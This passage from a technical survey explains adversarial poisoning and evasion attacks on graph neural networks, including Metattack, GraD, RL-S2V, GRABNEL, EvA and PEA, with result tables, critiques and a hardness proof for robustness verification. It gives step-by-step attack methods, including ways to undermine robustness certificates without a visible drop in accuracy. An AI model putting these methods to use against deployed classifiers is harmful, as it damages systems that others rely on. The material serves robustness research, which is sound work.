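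$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A).$$

The starting weights are random and do not depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/dA=0$.

The full attack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
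3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted classes as if they were correct, and differentiate it through all the training steps.
4. Multiply each derivative by $1-2A_{uv}$. This leaves the sign unchanged for an absent edge and reverses it for an existing one, since removing an edge lowers its entry.
5. Make the flip with the highest score that passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without neighbours.
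6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The attacker needs the predicted classes because he wants to cause errors on nodes whose true classes he does not know. Zügner and Günnemann call this version Meta-Self. Meta-Train instead maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the theory that a model with a high training error will probably do badly on the other nodes too. But a model can fit its labelled nodes well and still classify the others badly, so Meta-Train can miss useful attacks.

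### Memory and cheaper gradients

Metattack requires one training run per flip, or 399 runs for a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora-ML. Its memory use is $O(N^2+T|\theta|)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes, $T$ the number of training steps and $|\theta|$ the number of weights. For Cora-ML, the weight matrix has $2{,}879\times7$ entries, so storing it at 100 steps takes about 2 million numbers, while the adjacency matrix has 7.9 million entries. On larger graphs, the $N^2$ term dominates. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

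The simplest approximation trains the surrogate and then treats its final weights as constants. This removes the second term of the meta-gradient, so in the example above it would give the harmful edge a score of zero.

Zügner and Günnemann propose a better approximation, which adds up the ordinary gradients from every training step. It requires no second derivatives or record of earlier weights, but it still requires a score for every pair of nodes. A-Meta-Train adds up gradients of the training loss, and A-Meta-Both gives equal weight to that loss and the loss on predicted classes. In the example, the test node's loss has a zero gradient at every step, but the labelled node's loss has a gradient of about 1.08 after the training step, so A-Meta-Train would add the harmful edge.

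An attacker can also unroll fewer steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, Meta-Self raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7% instead of 24.5%, but on the political blogs it raised the error to only 17.4% instead of 22.5%. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) uses a similarly shortened meta-gradient for a different purpose, to find a graph with a given number of edges on which a model trains about as well as on the original.

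### What Metattack achieved in 2019

Metattack was the first poisoning attack designed to lower a node classifier's accuracy across the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes and let each attack change 5% of the edges. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the changed graph. DICE uses the true classes of all nodes to randomly remove edges within classes and add edges between classes.

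| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Final weights as constants | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with true classes | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Treating the final weights as constants made the attack almost useless, so the effect of edges on training mattered a great deal. Knowing the true classes gave no consistent advantage, which suggests that errors in the predicted classes did little to weaken the attack. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges was enough to make a GCN less accurate than logistic regression on the words alone.

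Smaller budgets had much less effect. With 1% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the error only from 16.6% to 17.0%. The changes also transferred unevenly to DeepWalk, which learns from random walks. DeepWalk's error on the political blogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer, it stayed at about 35%, while DICE raised it to 39.1%.

About 71% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were new edges between nodes of different classes. DICE also adds such edges but did far less damage, so the choice of which nodes to connect must matter. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight tendency to join distant nodes with few neighbours, and left open what makes these edges so harmful.

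They also tested whether the harm came from the changed edges or from the weights learned from them. After an attack on 25% of Cora-ML's edges, weights trained on the original graph still gave 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the original. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the original. So a defender who discovered this attack after training could not repair the model just by restoring the edges.

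Allowing feature changes as well as edge changes did not help the attack. With a 10% budget on Citeseer, the error was 37.2% with both kinds of change and 38.6% with edge changes alone, a difference within the uncertainty. Zügner and Günnemann attribute the result to the fact that both kinds of change count equally against the budget. But a perfect search could have ignored the features and done at least as well as with edges alone, so any real loss would have to come from the scoring or the greedy search.

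Researchers still use Metattack to produce poisoned graphs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) computes the changes on a linear GCN, then retrains the component that converts graph information into input for a language model. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict missing edges.

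### Correcting the gradient's bias

Metattack's cross-entropy loss can waste budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, as it does in evasion attacks. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace this to one factor in the gradient. If $p$ is the probability of a node's assumed class, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial A}=-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}.$$

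The factor $1/p$ grows as $p$ falls, so the nodes that the attack has already fooled get the most weight.

The GraD attack multiplies each node's loss by $p$ and treats that multiplier as a constant, which cancels the $1/p$ factor in the gradient. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the probabilities $p$.

The result gives every node equal importance only for changes in probability, although Liu and colleagues describe it without that restriction. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at the decision boundary. In this case, $p=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\ell/2)\big)$, where $\ell$ is the lead of the correct class before softmax, so GraD's loss is the tanh margin of Geisler and colleagues with a gentler slope, up to a constant factor and offset.

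The table shows a GCN's accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 69.5% |

After GraD, fewer nodes had very low probabilities than after Meta-Self, which supports the explanation. GraD also mostly outperformed Meta-Self on two other kinds of network. One exception was on the political blogs, where GraphSAGE, another model that combines information from neighbours, had 66.0% accuracy after GraD and 64.1% after Meta-Self. The paper's formulas do not specify whether GraD's gradient passes through the training steps, so the loss may not be the only difference between the two attacks.

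Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) use certificates to allocate the budget in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*. They make many randomly altered copies of the graph, train a model on each, and take the most common prediction for every node. From the share of models that agree, they calculate how many flips provably cannot change that combined prediction. The attack gives more weight to nodes where this number is small.

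Wang and colleagues report that these weights substantially improved existing evasion and poisoning attacks. However, the certificate is only a lower limit on what a node can withstand, so a node with a small certificate may still be hard to attack. Computing the certificate for poisoning also takes many training runs before the attack begins.

### Three shortcuts

An attacker can avoid the inner problem by computing the changes on a fixed surrogate, as Nettack does. The victim then trains on the changed graph. This can work well for single targets. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, one Nettack flip on Cora misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets without retraining and 33.5% with retraining. Nettack is less practical as a global attack. When Zügner and Günnemann ran it on one random target after another, it raised the error on Citeseer to 31.9%, compared with 34.6% for Meta-Self, and did not finish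 within three days on the other two graphs.

The attacker can also run a global evasion attack, such as PGD, on a trained copy of the victim and use the changed graph for poisoning. The main risk is that the changes work only against that copy. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph during training, the changes worked only if the victim started from the same random weights. They solved this by training several copies from different initial weights and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each PGD step.

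Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD, which combines unrolled training with projection. It works like PGD, except that each update involves training the model on the current fractional graph and differentiating through that training.

Meta-PGD can reverse an early choice, which greedy Metattack rarely does. It also needs one training run per update rather than one per flip, so a larger budget does not require more runs. However, it sometimes made no progress when all probabilities started at zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that starting from a graph that another attack had already changed could help.

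Mujkanovic and colleagues report that attacks with meta-gradients almost always did more damage than transferred evasion attacks, and that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack. They rank the alternating min-max method of Xu, Chen and colleagues below a transferred evasion attack, although it performed roughly as well as Metattack in its original tests. These comparisons cover only global attacks. For single targets, Mujkanovic and colleagues used only transferred evasion attacks.

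### Changing the graph before and after training

An attacker with lasting access to a graph could change it both before and after training. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, give such an attacker one budget for both stages and test two designs:

- **Sequential attack:** Poison the graph with half the budget, let the victim train, then spend the other half on an evasion attack.
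- **Joint attack:** Divide the budget in the same way, but simulate the later evasion attack at every step of the poisoning search. The poisoning stage can then look for changes that make the trained model easier to attack.

Both combined attacks use PR-BCD to save memory, with unrolled training in the poisoning stage. The table shows test-node accuracy under the stronger of the two, with a total budget of 5% of the edges. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

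| Model and graph | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| GCN, Cora, test nodes added after training | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| GCN, PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| GAT, Cora | 69% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| GAT, PubMed | 73% | 38% | 41% | 20% |

The accuracies are low partly because the test set contains only 10% of the nodes. On Cora, the attacker has 263 flips for 271 test nodes, about one per node. With larger test sets, evasion became much harder, while poisoning and the combined attack weakened less.

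PubMed is especially vulnerable to poisoning because only 60 of its 19,717 nodes are labelled. The budget is about 2,200 edge flips, counting each undirected edge once. That is 37 flips per labelled node, compared with about two on Cora. An attacker could surround every labelled node with false neighbours without using the whole budget.

Poisoning a GCN on Cora lowered accuracy by 7 points when the test nodes arrived only after training, compared with 32 points when they were present throughout. This is probably because the attacker could not target nodes that were not yet in the graph. Poisoning still made the later evasion attack more effective, since the combined attack did more damage than evasion alone in this setting too.

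*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion. This holds for the GCN on PubMed but not for the GAT on Cora, where evasion alone did more damage than the combined attack, which splits its budget equally between poisoning and evasion. The best combined attack is always at least as strong as the best evasion attack, because the attacker could save the whole budget until after training. The fixed split rules out that option, so the result reflects the design of the attack, not a disadvantage of being able to attack both before and after training.

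Planning ahead for the evasion attack added little. The joint and sequential attacks were often within one standard error of each other, and simulating the evasion attack for more iterations made no significant difference. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the search space may be too large to predict, during poisoning, which edges the evasion attack will change.

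## Search without gradients

An attacker can search by changing the graph, checking the model's new output and keeping the changes that help. If the model outputs a probability for each class, the attacker can see whether a change brought it closer to a mistake. With only the predicted class, the attacker can't see any progress until the prediction changes.

Attackers search without gradients for two reasons. Some cannot compute gradients because they have no access to the model's parameters. They need methods that use few queries, since querying someone else's model may cost money or attract attention. Others, mostly researchers testing their own models, have the gradients but distrust them, because a gradient can be a poor estimate of a flip's effect and accuracy has no useful gradient. They can run the model as often as their computer allows. Papers describe both kinds of attack as black-box,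 although a method that needs half a million queries is of little use to an attacker without access to the parameters.

### Learning which edges to flip

Dai and colleagues treat an attack as a series of decisions and use reinforcement learning to make them. Their attack, RL-S2V, flips one edge at a time and receives a reward only after the last flip. The reward is +1 if the model is now wrong and −1 if it is still right, so the attack needs only the model's predicted class.

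The attack learns a value function, which estimates the final reward that will follow from each possible choice. Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge separately. On Cora, this means scoring about 5,400 nodes per flip instead of 3.7 million pairs. If $s$ is the current graph, $s'$ the graph after flipping the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $r$ the reward, the two value functions satisfy

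$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_v Q_2(s,u,v),\qquad Q_2(s,u,v)=r+\max_{u'}Q_1(s',u').$$

No choices remain after the last flip, so $Q_2$ for that flip is just the reward. If the values are exact, choosing the two ends one at a time works as well as choosing them together, because $Q_1$ is the value of the first end when paired with the best second end.

A value function can also assign high values to flips that only work together. In the earlier example with nodes $u$ and $x$, neither useful flip had any effect alone. With a budget of two, each has an exact value of +1, since the other can follow, while the useless flip $u$–$a$ has a value of −1. These values are hard to learn because the attacker has to find successful combinations by chance before any reward can guide it towards them.

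RL-S2V estimates the values with a graph neural network and uses the same network for every graph it attacks, so after training it can attack a new graph without querying the victim.

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues also built a genetic algorithm. It keeps 100 candidate sets of edge flips and scores each by the victim model's loss, so the attacker needs access to the model's confidence. It creates new candidates by combining flips from two good ones and moving one end of some flips to another node. Ten rounds take about 1,000 evaluations per graph.

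The researchers tested the attacks on an artificial task in which the victim model classified random graphs as having one, two or three connected components. They rejected any edge flip that changed the number of components, so an attack succeeded only if the victim misclassified the graph. The table shows the victim's accuracy with two steps of message passing, and the accuracy of a GCN on Cora when the attacker could delete one nearby edge.

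| Attack | Feedback | Components, 15–20 nodes | Components, 90–100 nodes | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% |
| Random | None | 78.7% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 69.5% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| Genetic | Confidence | 39.9% | 65.5% | 71.2% |
| RL-S2V | Predicted class | 42.9% | 66.1% | 71.2% |

The gradient attack did badly on the component task. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because the victim adds all the node values together, which makes the gradients for most edges look similar. On Cora, all three searches came within a percentage point of the 70.7% that an exhaustive search reached.

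The small graphs are too easy to test a search method properly. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, allowing one flip per graph to match the original setting. A graph with 20 nodes has only 190 pairs of nodes, so an attacker could try every flip with fewer queries than the genetic algorithm uses. The random attack in the table gets one attempt at each graph, but it became a very strong baseline when Wan and colleagues allowed it up to 400 queries.

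Because these tests allow only one flip per graph, they also provide little evidence about whether RL-S2V can plan several flips ahead. They do show that what it learns carries over to new graphs and targets. On 150 new graphs with 15 to 20 nodes, it reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 44.0% without any queries, while random flips reduced it to 78.0%. On new Cora targets, it did about half as much damage as an exhaustive search.

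Later work extended reinforcement learning to other kinds of change. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the same learning method to inject new nodes, which they considered more realistic than editing existing edges. The survey also reports that ReWatt, the rewiring attack by Ma and colleagues, outperformed RL-S2V. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents an attack that works without knowing the victim's task. It uses Q-learning to distort the target's neighbourhood as much as possible, assuming that a large enough distortion will harm most models.

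### A cheap statistical model of the victim

RL-S2V spends many queries on training. Wan and colleagues designed GRABNEL to attack each graph with as few queries as possible. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a cheap statistical model of the victim's responses and uses it to choose the next query. The attack can see the victim's class probabilities but not its parameters or training data:

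1. Query the victim with a few random one-flip changes and record the attack loss for each. The loss rises above zero when the prediction becomes wrong.
2. Describe each changed graph by a list of counts. In a molecule, for example, these would include the number of carbon atoms and the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly two carbons and an oxygen.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from these counts and estimates its own uncertainty.
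4. Run a genetic algorithm on the regression to find promising flips, then query the victim with the best few.
5. Add the results to the data, fit the regression again and repeat. When this stage's share of the queries runs out, keep the best flip and start searching for another.

The genetic algorithm can make many queries here because they go only to the regression. It ranks flips by expected improvement, the average amount by which a flip would beat the best loss so far, with worse results counted as zero. Suppose the best loss so far is −0.1. A flip certain to give −0.2 has an expected improvement of zero. A flip equally likely to give −0.8 or 0.2 has an expected improvement of $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, so GRABNEL would try it first even though its average result is worse.

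GRABNEL searches for one flip at a time, which keeps the regression task manageable but makes the search greedy. A later stage can still reverse an earlier flip.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy on three graph-classification datasets. IMDB-M and COLLAB contain collaboration networks of actors and researchers, and PROTEINS contains protein structures. The "sequential random" attack works in the same stages as GRABNEL but picks its queries at random.

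| Attack | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Random | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| Genetic | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| Gradient | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| Sequential random | 46.2% | 10.1% | 49.8% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% |

GRABNEL did about as well as the gradient attack on COLLAB and far better on PROTEINS, without access to gradients. The regression clearly helped on COLLAB, whose graphs are larger, but on PROTEINS sequential random search did just as well as GRABNEL.

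The PROTEINS figures depend on a generous budget of $0.03n^2$ flips for a graph with $n$ nodes. The average protein has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so the attacker gets 45 flips and, at 40 queries per flip, 1,800 queries. A protein with that many changes may no longer belong to its original class. With a tenth of this budget, GRABNEL reduced accuracy to 26.4%, and sequential random reduced it to 32.1%. With a thirtieth, or about one flip for an average protein, accuracy fell to 52.6% under GRABNEL and 60.5% under sequential random. The statistical model is therefore most useful when harmful flips are hard to find.

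On the component task, Wan and colleagues allowed GRABNEL up to 100 queries per graph. It did more damage than RL-S2V with orders of magnitude fewer queries in total. RL-S2V would compare better for an attacker with many targets, because it is trained once and can then attack new graphs without queries, while GRABNEL needs new queries for each graph.

GRABNEL can also inject nodes. In a test on a fake-news detector, it added up to 5% more accounts to each discussion and gave them features typical of new users. This reduced the detector's effectiveness by about a third. Random injection also worked fairly well, because most discussions were small enough to search almost completely.

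### When only the predicted class is visible

GRABNEL learns from unsuccessful queries through changes in the victim's confidence. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also assumes that the attacker can see these changes, for attacks on single nodes. It leaves to future work the case where the attacker sees only the predicted class, so every unsuccessful query returns the same answer.

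Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) get around this in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*. They first find a set of flips that changes the prediction, then try to make the set smaller. They give each possible flip a number, scale the numbers so that their squares add up to 1, and multiply them all by $\lambda$. The attack makes every flip whose final number is at least 0.5.

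As $\lambda$ grows, flips with larger numbers pass the threshold first. The numbers therefore rank the flips, and $\lambda$ determines how many are made, starting from the top. If three flips have the numbers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, the first happens at $\lambda=0.625$, the second at 1 and the third at about 1.5. A binary search finds the value of $\lambda$ at which the predicted class changes. This value gives the attacker a continuous measure to improve, even though each query returns only a class.

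A small $\lambda$ does not always mean few flips. A flip happens when its value, multiplied by $\lambda$, reaches 0.5. At $\lambda\approx0.71$, two flips with values 0.87 and 0.5 give 0.61 and 0.35, so only the first happens, but if both values are 0.71, both flips happen. Mu and colleagues therefore use an objective that depends on the ranking as well as on $\lambda$.

To improve the ranking, the attack shifts the numbers slightly in random directions and estimates which shifts lower the objective. The attacker only needs to know whether each shift raises or lowers it. In principle, this takes one query, rather than the many needed for a binary search. The attacker scales the shifted numbers to the old objective value and checks whether the class still changes. On IMDB, the attack with this one-query method needed 13.9% as many queries as the attack without it.

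With a 10% budget, the attack succeeded on about 92% of graphs in NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, compared with about 75% for RL-S2V. The size of that budget is unclear because Mu and colleagues describe it as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of node pairs. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds, 10% would mean 3 flips by the first definition and 43 by the second.

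The method also needs a lot of computation on large graphs, because it ranks every pair of nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say it does not scale well even to a few thousand nodes, and that an attack using approximate gradients can at best match one using exact gradients.

### EvA's genetic search

Akhondzadeh and colleagues returned to genetic search because they distrusted the gradient. Their attack, EvA, lowers accuracy over a chosen set of test nodes. It needs only the model's predicted classes and the correct classes of those nodes, which it compares to calculate accuracy. Each candidate solution is a list of numbers, one for each edge flip in the budget, and each number identifies a pair of nodes to connect or disconnect.

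The lists take far less memory than a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. For 1,024 candidates on Cora-ML with a budget of 150 flips, the table would have about 4 billion entries, while the lists contain about 154,000 numbers.

The search works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random lists, in which every flip involves at least one node under attack.
2. Apply each list to the original graph, run the victim and calculate its accuracy on the nodes under attack. This accuracy is the candidate's fitness, and lower is better.
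3. Choose parents by tournament: draw two lists at random and take the one with the lower accuracy.
4. Join parts of two parents to make a new list, which is known as crossover.
5. Mutate the new lists by replacing each number with probability 1%.
6. Keep the best lists, add the new ones and repeat for 500 rounds.

A tournament between only two lists favours better lists without letting a few of them dominate the population. A list of average quality still wins about half its tournaments, so it can pass on a useful flip.

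In a worked example, a graph has six nodes, and its 15 node pairs are numbered in order: 1–2 is number 1, 1–3 is number 2, and so on up to 5–6, number 15. The attacker targets nodes 1, 2 and 3 and can flip at most four pairs.

| Candidate | List | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 2, 7, 9, 12 | 1–3, 2–4, 2–6, 3–6 |
| Second parent | 4, 7, 11, 5 | 1–5, 2–4, 3–5, 1–6 |
| After crossover | 2, 7, 11, 5 | 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 1–6 |
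| After mutation | 2, 7, 11, 8 | 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 2–5 |

Crossover takes the first two numbers from one parent and the last two from the other. (EvA uses 30 crossover points by default because its lists are much longer.) Suppose the new list makes the model misclassify node 1, and mutation selects the list's last number. EvA requires the replacement to involve a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly, which here means node 2 or node 3. It draws 2–5. Replacing 1–6 might make the model classify node 1 correctly again, so the next evaluation will show whether the change was worthwhile.

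EvA evaluates many candidates at once by combining their modified graphs into one large graph. No edges connect the modified graphs to each other, so a single run of the model gives the same predictions as running it on each graph separately.

On large graphs, EvA divides the nodes under attack into groups and attacks them in turn, giving each group a proportionate share of the budget and keeping the flips found for earlier groups. With $M$ possible flips, a list of ten has about $M^{10}$ possibilities, while two successive lists of five have about $2M^5$. The smaller space can exclude combinations that span both groups, but it is much easier to search well.

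### How much damage EvA does, and why

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA caused an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average compared with the best previous attack. They must mean percentage points, because the gap between EvA and PR-BCD for a GCN on Cora-ML averages 10.5 points over six budgets from 1% to 20%, while as a share of the accuracy that PR-BCD leaves, it averages 18%. The gap ranges from 1.6 points with a 1% budget to 16.5 points with a 10% budget.

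These budgets are percentages of the edges at the attacked nodes, not of all edges in the graph. On Cora-ML, where a tenth of the nodes are attacked, a 10% budget is roughly 150 flips for 281 nodes.

The next table shows which parts of EvA matter most. The basic version uses cross-entropy as its fitness function and replaces flips with random pairs from anywhere in the graph. The figures show a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack.

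| Version | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Restricted mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy as fitness | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| Both (EvA) | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| PR-BCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |

Changing the fitness from cross-entropy to accuracy made by far the biggest difference, and was enough to beat PR-BCD even without the restricted mutation. But PR-BCD already uses the tanh margin instead of cross-entropy, and EvA performed only slightly worse with a margin-based fitness than with accuracy. This suggests that the search itself also contributes to EvA's advantage.

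The paper's direct comparison with the genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues probably understates how much EvA improves on it. The paper's figures for that algorithm almost exactly match those for the version with restricted mutation, so the baseline seems to include one of EvA's own improvements.

EvA and PR-BCD both mostly connect nodes with few neighbours, but EvA uses more of its flips on nodes with many neighbours and on nodes with large margins than PR-BCD does. This departs from targeting the nodes with the smallest margins first, and suggests that an attack can gain by choosing flips that affect several nodes at once.

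Much of EvA's power depends on adding many edges to individual nodes. When the researchers capped the growth of each node's degree at 50%, accuracy on Cora-ML after a 10% attack rose from 42.0% to 56.1%. EvA still did better than LR-BCD, the gradient attack with per-node budgets, which reduced accuracy to 64.4%. The researchers describe EvA as consistently better in this setting, but in their own PubMed results with a 15% budget, LR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 56.8%, while the constrained EvA reduced it to 61.0%.

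### Whether gradient attacks really get stuck

Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that EvA outperforms PR-BCD because it explores widely, while PR-BCD gets stuck in a local optimum. Their main results are weak evidence for this because the two attacks had unequal resources. EvA evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 512,000 in total. PR-BCD runs the model 600 times, with a gradient calculation each time.

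Counting model runs exaggerates the difference in computation, because each PR-BCD run also scores half a million candidate edges. Time and memory are fairer measures. The researchers compared the two attacks on both measures, using PubMed and varying EvA's rounds and population size, and PR-BCD's steps and block size. With less than a minute of running time, the attacks performed about equally well. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving while PR-BCD hardly changed.

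This is better evidence that PR-BCD gets stuck. But besides taking more steps or using larger blocks, a researcher could use the extra time to restart PR-BCD many times from different random blocks and keep the best result. This would be a closer match to EvA's large population.

Results on the large citation graph arXiv also suggest that how an attack organises its search matters as much as whether it uses gradients. With a 1% budget and no grouping, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. Dividing the nodes into 98 groups lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. Grouping also strengthened PR-BCD substantially, so gradients could achieve more than its ungrouped result showed. EvA remained stronger, but it needed about 1.3 million candidate evaluations (98 groups × 300 rounds × 45 candidates).

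Researchers with a copy of the model can run this many evaluations. An outsider who could submit one changed graph per second would need almost six days for even the 512,000 evaluations on Cora-ML, and every submission would contain about 150 flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations can be unrealistic and leave a version that needs fewer to future work.

### Attacking certificates and prediction sets

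EvA can optimise any objective that a program can score, as long as the score reflects small improvements. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used this flexibility to attack two methods meant to make predictions more trustworthy.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a given prediction. Here the proof is based on a model's votes over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and a node receives a certificate if its winning class has a large enough share of the votes. EvA's fitness is the number of nodes that still receive a certificate.

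Drawing a new set of random copies for each candidate would take a lot of computation, so the attack reuses one set and redraws only the edges that the candidate flips. It recalculates the certificates properly at the end. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget pushed certified accuracy, the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions, below that of a model that ignores edges. The voting model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack reduces the number of certificates the defender has but doesn't disprove any of them.

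The other target is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. A user can ask for sets that contain the correct class, say, 90% of the time. The method calculates its threshold from nodes whose classes are known, and the guarantee assumes that these nodes and the test nodes are interchangeable. EvA changes edges to break this assumption. One version of the attack makes the sets contain the correct class less often than guaranteed, and another makes them larger and so less useful. Both worked against an ordinary GCN and, to a lesser extent, against one with adversarial training.

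### One query and no search

PEA, the attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), queries the model once and uses the output to calculate how to connect new nodes to the graph, so it needs no iterative search. It does need the model's final values for each node. In node classification these are the ordinary class scores, but in graph classification they are internal values from before the model combines its nodes, which many services would not reveal.

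The calculation comes from a two-layer linear model. Let $H=X\Theta$ contain the class scores from each node's own features, and let $B$ contain the weights of the links between existing and new nodes. The new nodes have zero features, so they contribute no information of their own, but they create new two-step paths between existing nodes. The outputs for the existing nodes therefore change by $BB^{\mathsf T}H$. Kohli and Sikdar prove that, if the squares of the weights in $B$ may add up to at most $\Delta^2$, the largest change comes from

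$$B=\Delta\,u_1v^{\mathsf T},$$

where $u_1$ is the eigenvector of $HH^{\mathsf T}$ with the largest eigenvalue and $v$ is any vector of length 1. The attacker cannot see $H$, so PEA uses the model's outputs $Z$ in its place.

The inequality Kohli and Sikdar use to justify this substitution does not guarantee that increasing $BB^{\mathsf T}Z$ also increases the real effect, $BB^{\mathsf T}H$. If the new node links only to a node whose own score is zero and whose output comes entirely from its neighbours, $BB^{\mathsf T}Z$ is positive while the real effect is zero. The substitution is more reasonable in a homophilic graph, where a node's output usually resembles the score from its own features.

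A large change in the outputs may also cause no mistakes. Suppose three nodes are linked only to themselves and have scores of 2, 2 and 1, where a positive score means the correct class. With $\Delta=1$ and one new node, the best weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. They raise the scores by 2, 2 and 1, which doubles each score and makes the model more confident in its correct answers. In a regression task, where the output is a quantity such as a molecule's energy, the same change would be a serious error. PEA may therefore suit regression better than classification, although Kohli and Sikdar report that it lowers performance on both.

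The budget restricts the squares of the weights rather than the number of edge flips, so a single new node can link weakly to every node in the graph. An attacker could do this only if the victim accepted links of any weight, including negative ones when the eigenvector has negative entries. Kohli and Sikdar note that filtering the model's inputs can prevent much of the worst damage.

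## Exact solutions and guarantees

When a heuristic attack fails, either no allowed change alters the prediction or the search missed one that does. Only a certificate can establish that no such change exists.

Suppose a model classifies 100 nodes correctly and an attacker may make three flips against each of them. A heuristic attack changes 40 predictions, and a certificate proves that 35 others are robust. The remaining 25 nodes are undecided, so the number of vulnerable nodes is between 40 and 65. A stronger attack can raise the lower bound, and a better certificate can reduce the upper one. If an exact method finishes, it settles the undecided nodes and the two bounds become equal.

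These counts treat each node separately. If all 100 nodes share a budget of three flips, the attacker may be unable to change 40 predictions at once. The 35 certificates still hold, because no graph within the budget changes any of the certified predictions.

### How hard the exact question is

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, prove that deciding whether a prediction is safe is coNP-complete, even for a fixed two-layer network that sums or averages over neighbours. Equivalently, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete. Running the model on the changed graph is a quick way to check a proposed attack, but there is no known check of similar speed that works for every safe prediction.

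The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of a list of positive integers add up to a target. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the corresponding graph has a node $v$ with four neighbours. Each neighbour has a single feature, with values 3, 5, 8 and −11 respectively, and the attacker may delete edges. If $S$ is the sum of the remaining neighbours' features, the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(S)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-S)$, and the second adds them to get $|S|$. The model predicts one class if $|S|$ is above one half and the other if it is below.

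$S$ starts at 5. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with the value 5 leaves $3+8-11=0$, which changes the prediction. The budget is one less than the number of edges, so the attacker cannot reach zero by deleting them all. An attack therefore exists exactly when some of the integers add up to the target. This means that a fast method for every robustness question would also solve subset-sum.

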